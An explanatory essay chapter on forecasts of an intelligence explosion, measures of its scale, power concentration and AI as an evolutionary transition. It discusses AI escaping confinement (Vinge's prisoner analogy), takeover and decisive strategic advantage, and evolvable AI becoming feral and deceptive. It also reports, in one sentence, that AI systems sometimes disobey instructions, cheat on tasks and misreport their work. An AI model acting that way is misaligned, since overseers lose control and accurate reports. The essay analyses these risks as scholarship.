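# How Much Would Greater Intelligence Change the World, and Who Would Gain Power?

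## What is being forecast, and how its size is measured

Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) is the best-known modern statement of the idea that a sharp rise in intelligence would remake the world. Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. It opens with the claim that technology has brought people to the edge of change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", which would be caused by the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. Vinge called this event a singularity, meaning a point past which the old ways of thinking about human affairs stop working, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates, so as of December 2026 about four years of that window remain.

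The effect on power depends heavily on whether the claim is true. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. Those checks would fail if a gap like the one between humans and other animals separated two countries, or people and machines. If AI turns out to be more like electricity, the gains and losses will come through kinds of competition that existing institutions already handle, well or badly. Vinge also doubted that anyone could stop the competition to automate, because each advance brings so much economic and military advantage that a government that forbids it merely leaves it to someone else.

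### Intelligence, and the ways to get more of it

Psychologists and computer scientists have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed many definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and found some recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when the goal or the environment changes. Legg and Hutter summarized these features as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this definition among the closest things researchers have to a consensus.

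The definition suits this question because it fits a person, a crow or a computer program equally well, and it doesn't require the agent to be a single brain. IQ would not work here. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that an IQ score only places one person relative to a larger group whose average is 100, which is not much use when one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the whole group shifts as technology improves. The words "wide range" matter because remembering digits and doing sums, which once looked like hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a machine, and even chess largely comes down to brute-force search.

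The definition concerns achieving goals and leaves aside whether an agent is conscious. It also leaves open how much a very intelligent agent would get done in a year, since that depends on its tools and materials and on what people let it do. Much of the disagreement over forecasts like Vinge's is about how much these factors would limit what such an agent could do.

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about. Engineers might build computers that surpass people. Large computer networks and their users might come to act as one superhuman mind. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair could reasonably be considered a single, more intelligent being. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, in contrast to building separate machine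 minds. The term covers anything that raises people's problem-solving ability, so it also includes biological improvement.

Amplifying human intelligence can be as ordinary as giving someone a computer. In 1993 Vinge reckoned that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He thought amplification was very likely the easier route, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. By 2010 he had dropped biology as a separate entry on his list and added fine-grained networks of sensors and processors embedded in people and in everything they make. He also noted that the human part of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine part can grow much further.

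Who would gain power depends on the route to greater intelligence. Amplifying individuals' intelligence would favour whoever got the treatment or device first. Vinge worried that this would create a "rather sinister elite", because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition. With a separate machine mind, the first question is whether its owners would control it at all.

### Machines that design machines

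The machine route is unusual in that its product may be able to do the work that produced it. The British statistician I. J. Good explored this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so, in a passage Vinge later quoted, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Repeating this process would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected the machine to run on "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that today's neural networks have so far supported. He also thought it would more likely than not arrive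 before the end of the twentieth century, but it did not.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" has since come to mean, more broadly, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs because AI systems do the work of improving AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use it in roughly this way in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, and Chan and colleagues describe its size roughly as years of advances happening in months or less. To start such a process, a machine has to be good at AI research, but it doesn't have to beat people at everything. Software gets most of the attention because an improved program can be used immediately to develop its successor, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

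Defined this way, an intelligence explosion is an event in one industry, and it could happen without immediately transforming everything else. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because running scientific experiments, building supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulation all take time.

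By late 2026 AI systems were doing a good part of AI research. They write most of the code inside the companies that build them. At Anthropic, one of the leading developers, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks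 that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

### Three yardsticks

Calling a change "as big as the industrial revolution" means little without a way to measure it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) examines four published definitions of "transformative" AI and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, including the two that name the industrial revolution. Most arguments about scale rely on one of three measures, often without saying which, and the three can give quite different results for the same event.

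On the evolutionary yardstick, a change is major if it alters the unit that reproduces or the way living things store and pass on information. The complex cell, for example, arose when microbes that had reproduced on their own merged and could afterwards reproduce only together. The rise of humankind remade the planet but does poorly on the stricter version of this test, which is awkward for Vinge's comparison. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry included the step from primate societies to human societies, with language, in their original list of major transitions in 1995. Later lists leave it out because, as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains, no free-living creatures became parts of a larger individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats tools, language and culture the same way, because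 they redirected human evolution without changing the unit on which natural selection acts.

The economic yardstick is the time that world output takes to double. If output grows by a fraction *g* every year, the doubling time in years is

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. One growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6. Over a quarter of a century the slower economy roughly doubles and the faster one becomes about 700 times as large, which is why a difference in growth rates that looks modest on paper can separate an ordinary future from an unrecognisable one.

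The grant-maker Open Philanthropy puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion. Output had doubled in the 19 years since 2000, growing about 3.7% a year. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth of 30% a year would amaze economists today, but it would make the industrial economy double only about six times as fast. By Hanson's estimates, the shifts to farming and to industry each sped up growth more than fiftyfold.

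Output is an imperfect guide to who is in charge. The political yardstick is a matter of who can outproduce or coerce whom, and it is relative where the economic one is absolute. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. It would produce half of the total in a little under five years and nine-tenths of it in about fourteen. If every country grew at 30%, world output would soar and the shares would not move at all. (The lopsided case assumes that for fourteen years nobody else manages to copy, buy or steal whatever is driving the growth, which is a lot to assume.)

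The far end of this scale is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or dictate to all rivals. Military dominance is the obvious way to get one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores the economic way, in which the leader in AI outgrows everyone else without acting aggressively towards them. The same scale applies within a country, to a company that outgrows its regulator or an executive that no longer needs its officials' cooperation.

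### Speed, size and permanence

How fast a change comes, how large it is and whether anyone could undo it are separate matters, and none of the yardsticks captures all three. The QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 patent, is almost certainly here to stay even though many people think it a poor design, but the change it made is tiny. Nuclear weapons permanently altered war but had much less effect on the rest of life. Electricity reached nearly every part of life, but without the jump in measures of human well-being that came with the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use cases like these to build a scale for AI. Every level requires "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. Changes that meet this requirement rank higher the more areas of life they touch and the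 more extreme their effects.

Their levels don't include speed, which they leave as a question for further research. Speed and size vary independently. Farming changed how nearly everyone lived, yet on Hanson's estimates the farming economy took more than eight centuries to double. Hanson also observes that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost all of them slow down once the size of the total economy begins to limit them. A tenfold improvement in AI software within a year would therefore be strong evidence about speed in one sector but weak evidence about the size of the eventual effect on the world. Vinge himself distinguished speed from size in 2010, when he compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago. That event took millions of years, and he thought comparable variety might now appear in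 decades.

How long a lead lasts may matter more than either for the distribution of power. A rival can wait out a two-year lead in AI, unless the leader uses those two years to make the lead permanent. Early on, a temporary lead looks much like a lasting one. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest advantage in military research or operations into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to strike first. They also acknowledge that the spread of AI capabilities to others could help preserve existing checks on power.

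### Five views of the scale

Vinge and those who follow him expect a break like the origin of humankind, in which minds better than ours take over the work of discovery. Some evolutionary biologists see the possible start of a major evolutionary transition in which people and AI become parts of one larger individual. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025) describes a proposal of this kind by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg. Hanson's work supports a third expectation, a new economic era in which world output doubles many times faster than it has in the industrial era. Others disagree with all three and see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, whose effects will arrive only as fast as firms, governments and households learn to use it. Still others expect a slower rise through intelligence amplification, in which people become more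 capable and keep some influence over what happens next.

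## The view that the change would rival the rise of humankind

Vinge's comparison rests on how quickly different creatures can try things out. Animals can adapt and even invent, Vinge wrote in 1993, but often no faster than natural selection works. Natural selection weeds out a bad trait when the animals that carry it die. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so a hunter can drop a foolish plan unharmed. Vinge reckoned that such "what-if's" let us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such trials much faster than we do would open a gap like the one between us and other animals. Because the machines could also work on better machines, he expected each further step to take less time than the last.

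This claim depends on superhuman intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of technology approaching a "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Ordinary progress alone, in Vinge's view, would only bring more new technology than people would ever properly absorb. Vinge also rejected Good's hope that the machine would be docile. He thought a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

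### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished between machines that surpass people by thinking faster and machines that surpass them by thinking better. He called a sped-up human-like mind "weak superhumanity." He argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely confined, and asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner would have about a year to think for every half-minute that passed for the captors, and Vinge concluded that the prisoner would find a way out.

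A ratio of a million is not outlandish for the parts themselves. In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom points out that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while transistors run at gigahertz speeds, which is at least five million times faster. (One firing of a neuron and one tick of a chip don't do the same amount of thinking, so the speeds of two minds could differ by much less.)

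Strong superhumanity means a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog whose mind ran enormously faster than normal, and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would get through those thousand years in under nine hours, but it would presumably still think like a dog. Vinge found it hard to describe a strongly superhuman mind. He suggested that it could share thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of itself, and expand or shrink its self-awareness to fit the problem.

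Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed reveals a gap in his own argument. Running "what-if" trials faster produces only weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that works faster, but people differ from dogs in more than speed. A change as large as the rise of humankind seems to require strong superhumanity, a qualitatively better mind, and Vinge offered little support for that beyond his expectation that intelligent machines would make more intelligent ones.

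### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to turn that expectation into an argument whose steps a critic could attack one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that merely runs faster doesn't count as more intelligent. "AI" in his argument means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

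1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The argument's conclusion is that AI++, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans, will exist before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step depends on there being no "defeaters", which cover disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

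Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers who can plan ahead ought to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. The premise is much easier to accept now that AI systems finish research tasks that take experts days.

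The second premise depends on how the first human-level AI comes about. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. It is also the method behind today's leading systems, which counts in the premise's favour. A critic of the premise would have to hold that human intelligence happens to be at or near a limit, either on how intelligent anything can be or on what people can build. Chalmers finds neither limit very plausible, though he doesn't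 rule them out.

Most of the dispute is over the third premise. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount, δ, it is also a better designer, so it can build a successor that beats it by at least δ. The successor can do the same, and enough such steps lead to AI++. This works only if an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it began, however many generations followed. Logic alone can't settle which case is right, so the question has to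 be answered by measuring AI research itself.

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument works for any ability that amplifies itself. Programming is a candidate, because a system that programs better than people might write a system that programs better still. Other abilities would improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, which he finds more plausible for science than for happiness. This answers the objection but narrows the conclusion, because an explosion in programming ability would rival the rise of humankind only if it also brought the abilities that change the world.

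### From apes to people

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use human evolution, the one clear case, to argue that better minds change the world. Bostrom compares Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains are basically alike, though Witten's is somewhat larger and perhaps wired a little differently. Only about 250,000 generations separate each of them from their last common ancestor. Complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so Bostrom infers that the changes were relatively minor. Yet those changes took our lineage from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles. Another significant change in what does the thinking could therefore have enormous consequences.

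He also draws a lesson about power. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, but what happens to chimpanzees depends more on people than on chimpanzees. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the same point about gorillas and warns that humanity could end up in their position.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looks for evidence that improving the brain remained useful as our ancestors became more intelligent. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', though he thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference in ability. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation lets a smaller brain do the same thinking, and further thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink and free energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky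 concludes that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. Improvements were evidently still useful when brains reached roughly human size, though he admits that this reveals very little about how large the benefits were.

This is better evidence than the contrast between Kanzi and Witten, because it concerns the direction of a trend, but it covers only the range from ape to human. For intelligence beyond the human level, Yudkowsky argues that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms, whereas an AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

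### How much one precedent can support

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the most impressive returns on intelligence all come from one species, and he describes another way to explain them. Humans learned to pass knowledge between brains and across generations, and they crossed a threshold of abstraction that lets some of them learn algebra. If a species can cross such thresholds only once, machines can't repeat the gain, and cleverer machines might be to us what a very clever colleague is to an ordinary one. How much of human dominance came from individual intelligence, and how much from large numbers of people sharing knowledge, is a large, separate question.

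His answer is that humans have probably not crossed every threshold. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, so the benefits of sharing knowledge were not used up at the start. AI systems could go further by passing complete skills to one another or running thousands of copies of their best researcher. That is a good reason to expect more gains, but it doesn't show that they would match the earlier ones. Yudkowsky himself says that going from no shared knowledge to a little may be worth more than going from a little to perfect sharing.

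In a talk, Vinge (2005) compared the coming change to fire, farming, the printing press and the beginnings of life, and judged the rise of humankind "perhaps" the closest match. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion might be closer, although the rise of humans was still the most recent parallel. He had noticed how many different lines of research might lead to superhuman intelligence. If most or all of them succeeded, many new kinds of mind might appear at about the same time.

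The rise of humankind and the Cambrian explosion suggest different answers about who would hold power. After the rise of humankind, one species largely decided what happened to the others, whereas the Cambrian explosion produced a great variety of animals without any one species dominating the rest. Vinge left open whether "first-movers" would block other kinds of mind from developing, which would make the outcome more like the human case. He counted people and their near-term enhancements among the first movers, able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. He also thought that machines might welcome our continued presence as a backup in case of disaster.

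### From speed to importance

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate from the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Vinge moves quickly from the first to the second. A mind that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for telescope time, and Yudkowsky remarks that doubling the speed of astronomers' thought might only make them twice as frustrated by the wait. In 2005 Vinge raised a similar worry about computers, that the most software can achieve may rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then add the same fixed amount, so huge increases in speed would bring modest improvements.

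Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep. If equipment were holding them back, they would run it around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do. Progress in mathematics hardly depends on equipment at all. If instruments did become the bottleneck, people or machines would have a strong incentive to build faster ones, though he grants that progress might still be slow even then.

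The point about closing time supports only a limited speed-up. A laboratory that works eight hours a day could at most triple its use of its instruments, which is far short of a factor of a million. Strong superhumanity gives defenders a better argument. Yudkowsky suggests that more intelligent scientists might ask better questions and get more out of existing data, and those gains would not require waiting for new instruments. The case for a break like human origins therefore depends much more on better thinking than on faster thinking, even though Vinge's original argument was mostly about speed.

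### Sizing up an unknowable event

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had run into "an opaque wall across the future", and that he had "only analogies to point to" for what lay just beyond it. If nobody can know what comes after, it is hard to see how anyone could know it will be as big as the rise of humankind. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, disputed that the future is so opaque. He argued that goldfish can't understand people mainly because goldfish can't handle abstract ideas at all. Since people can, he saw little reason why more capable minds should be beyond our understanding.

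In 2005 Vinge put it more mildly, writing that what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". On that reading, a forecaster can say something about the size of the change without describing its contents. Chalmers, for example, defines AI++ by how far its intelligence exceeds ours and argues that it will arrive, but doesn't describe what it would do. Bostrom goes a little further. He argues that a mind extremely good at achieving its goals would push the future towards whatever it preferred, so knowing its preferences would tell us a good deal about that future.

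These replies make it reasonable to think the change could rival human origins. They don't show how large it would be, because that also depends on what such minds wanted and what they were free to do. Vinge thought in 2010 that people had learned nothing more about the world after the singularity, but that the run-up to it was easier to study. How much anyone could learn from the run-up depends on its length. In 2005 he contrasted a soft takeoff, which would take years, with a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

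## The view that it would be a major evolutionary transition

Vinge measured the coming change by how far the new minds would surpass ours. Biologists who study major evolutionary transitions look instead at what reproduces and how it passes information to its descendants. Some of them, including a founder of the theory, think AI could cause another such transition. They differ on what might result. People and AI systems could become parts of a single larger individual, or AI could become a separate, evolving form of life that competes with us.

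### Two tests and a list of eight

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry give two separate tests for a major evolutionary transition. A change passes the information test if it introduces a new way of storing or passing on information, as the switch from RNA to DNA did. It passes the individuality test if formerly independent creatures can afterwards replicate "only as part of a larger whole", a phrase the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) quotes in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. For example, the distant ancestors of our cells lived alone, but a skin cell can't normally leave the body and start its own lineage.

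The 1995 list had eight entries, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* sets out:

1. Replicating molecules gathered in compartments.
2. Independent replicators joined to form chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over from RNA.
4. Complex cells (eukaryotes) arose from simpler ones (prokaryotes).
5. Sexual populations arose from asexual ones.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to multicellular ones.
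7. Solitary animals gave rise to colonies, such as those of ants.
8. Primate societies became human societies, with language.

These events don't have much in common. The switch to DNA passes the information test, but it didn't combine free-living creatures into anything larger. In his review of the 1995 book, the biologist David Queller suggested that it was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell complained that the list includes events that meet no common standard and leaves out others that do. According to the blog post *Time for a revision?*, they also objected that the list treats evolution as progress. The list omits the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, which transformed life on Earth.

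Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, compares the problem of deciding what counts as a major transition to the one astronomers had with Pluto. After finding more than a thousand similar objects beyond Neptune, they needed a definition of a planet that they could apply consistently, and Pluto didn't meet it. Herron would define a major transition as a change that produces a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning things that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, so that natural selection can act on them. All eight versions of the list that Herron compares include complex cells, multicellular bodies and insect-style colonies, but only three include language and only two include the genetic code.

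Okasha would also keep only the individuality test, which removes the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex and language from the list. The remaining events are similar enough that a single theory might explain them, which is much of the reason for listing them together. Szathmáry defends keeping both tests because new individuals often need new ways of passing on information. For example, a dividing cell in a multicellular body has to pass on its specialised state as well as its genes, and an insect colony needs signals and social learning to act as a unit. His revised list from 2015 still ends with human societies and language.

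Szathmáry's defence gives a reason to take a new channel of inheritance seriously as a possible early step, but it doesn't show that a new individual will follow. Most of the field has nevertheless moved towards the narrower idea of a transition in individuality, a standard that is harder for AI to meet.

### Why human societies probably don't qualify

If countries or companies were already individuals in the biologists' sense, adding AI to them would be a modest step. Yohay Carmel explores this possibility in *Human societal development* (2023). He looks at a group's size, how specialised its members are, and whether they could survive apart from it. He identifies six transitions, from the first farming settlements in the Levant to, more tentatively, today's global network.

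Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, accepts that people now depend on one another far more than they used to, but denies that this makes a society an individual, mainly because societies rarely reproduce. Drawing on the biologist Daniel McShea, Nejad Kourki distinguishes three ways in which one thing can outcompete another. It can leave more offspring, grow larger (as a stand of aspen does when it spreads over a hillside), or last longer. Only reproduction reliably builds complex adaptations, because it supplies many varied offspring for selection to sort. Societies mostly persist or grow, as an empire does when it annexes its neighbours.

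McShea has other doubts, since people belong to overlapping groups, can usually change roles, and show little sign of becoming simpler as their societies become more complex. He concedes that his judgements are impressionistic because nobody has good figures on how often societies reproduce, grow and die. The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that people in foraging societies learn from many members of their community and from their surroundings. A custom therefore rarely has a single clear source, and selection can have little effect without lines of descent.

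The dispute matters for who gains power because the parts usually lose their independence in a transition in individuality. Carmel predicts that societies will exert increasing control over their members as the process advances. Nejad Kourki responds by citing David Graeber and David Wengrow, who point to early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine that developed sophisticated social systems without the same degree of top-down control. Societies can apparently become complex without that much control, though the two may often go together.

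Some biologists have suggested that humans are stalled partway through a transition from individuals to groups. Okasha warns against assuming that a partial transition will finish, because an intermediate level of cooperation may be stable. Multicellular life evolved at least sixteen times, yet the vast majority of lineages of bacteria and other prokaryotes never made a comparable transition. Heavy dependence on AI could likewise last indefinitely without producing anything a biologist would call a new individual.

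### People and AI as one individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that as people and AI depend on each other more, selection could start to act on the two together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes the early signs they see. AI already influences people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. Those who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it increasingly hard to manage without it. In one possible future, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the hub for information.

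These are signs of dependence, but dependence alone isn't enough for a major evolutionary transition. Most people alive today couldn't survive without farming either. A transition also requires reproduction, and Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes three ways AI could become involved in human reproduction and inheritance.

AI systems could become permanent infrastructure, lasting indefinitely without reproducing. Retraining would let them keep what they had learned, and by influencing human affairs they would change which people had the most descendants. Only people would reproduce, so there would be no lineage of human–AI pairs. Rainey's borderline case is a society whose institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems.

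AI systems could copy themselves with variations, evolve, and form lasting partnerships with people, much as two kinds of microbe once combined to form the complex cell. The partners' interests could diverge, so the partnership would need ways to punish or exclude partners that cheat.

**AI as an inheritance.** Institutions could ensure that every child received an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, an example Rainey first gave in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). A stable rule of transmission would be enough, without writing anything into human DNA, because person-AI pairs would then differ, have descendants and pass on their differences. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a transition.

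Today's AI is far from being passed down in families. A few companies train systems that millions of people share, and they replace those systems often, so a child's assistant inherits almost nothing from the one the child's parents used. Sterelny's point about customs without parents applies here too. Even under a strict rule of inheritance, selection on families would move at the pace of human generations, and forty generations take about a thousand years.

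Rainey's example of businesses avoids both difficulties. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. If a company's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision-making were all held in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new staff and produce a company much like the parent. Market competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. Such copying could happen many times within one human lifetime, and it would supply the numerous offspring that McShea finds missing in human societies.

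Rainey expects such companies to choose, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI system's routines. This would shift power inside a firm, but it wouldn't meet the individuality test, because employees could still have children without the company's involvement, whereas a cell can't reproduce independently of the body it belongs to.

A full transition could leave people in a much worse position. When the ancestors of the complex cell merged, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey sees nothing in evolutionary theory that would guarantee humans the role of the nucleus just because they built the AI. Hochberg is less worried and calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions also involved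 a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is a reasonable description of the whole cell, but it is less reassuring if humans end up in the mitochondrion's role.

### AI as a separate form of life

Something that arises within a lineage can become a separate lineage. Rainey describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that began as an animal's own cells, spread from one animal to another, and became long-lived lineages that evolve at their hosts' expense.

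Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, worry that AI could also escape in this way. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people decide which systems succeed and control their reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved without anyone designing them in Tierra, a digital world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

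This threat doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026) gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence. In it, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". This differs from Vinge's prospect because evolving software might do great damage well before it could match a person at science or strategy.

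It might also evolve much faster than animals do. An animal can't pass on what it learned during its life through its genes, but an AI system could hand everything it had learned to its copies and could design improvements without waiting for lucky mutations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a simple model to compare the speeds. In every generation, the members of a lineage choose between two actions, and only those who pick the successful one reproduce. If action A succeeds with probability *p*, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members choose A. A lineage that always chose one action would die out the first time the other one succeeded. If the fraction choosing A is *f* instead, the lineage loses

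*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

of expected logarithmic growth per generation. Suppose A succeeds 80% of the time but the lineage splits evenly between the two actions. It would typically fall about 18% further behind a well-adapted rival in each generation, and after ten generations it would be about a seventh of the rival's size.

Natural selection closes this gap by spreading the members that already behave well, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the start. Inherited learning removes that delay. If agents learn effectively enough, they adapt faster still when they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. But Lo and Zhao show that if the test measures the wrong thing, extra search only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, even while their measured performance improves. Selection on real outcomes can eventually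 correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

### Domesticated or feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems evolve in a loose sense, but they compare the process to the breeding of dogs and crops. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), they argue that AI systems would be dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. Until then, people choose which systems survive, and they generally want obedient ones. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates the underlying principle that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it, so there is less reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection produced in animals.

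Müller and his co-authors reply that animal breeders mostly changed traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. They say AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that developers made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

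The chess example shows that a system can have great ability without ambition, but it is weak evidence about AI agents. A chess program only chooses moves on a board, whereas developers now select agents for their ability to get things done in the world. Such agents are better able to escape control, but that doesn't by itself show that they would try.

The two sides also disagree about who does the breeding. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so Müller and his colleagues think the development of such models looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry points out that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders. Having many breeders with different tastes might even make it less likely that all AI systems would develop the same selfish traits. If criminals bred AI for fraud or hacking, Boudry wouldn't count that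 as blind evolution, because the harm would still come from human intentions. The distinction affects the remedy, since police can pursue criminals but not a selection pressure.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what market selection does to AI agents. They put twenty copies of one language model, which differed only in their standing instructions, in a market for answers to arithmetic problems. Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a successful agent, using the same language model to reword the copy's instructions. Nobody told the agents the payment rules or how well they were doing.

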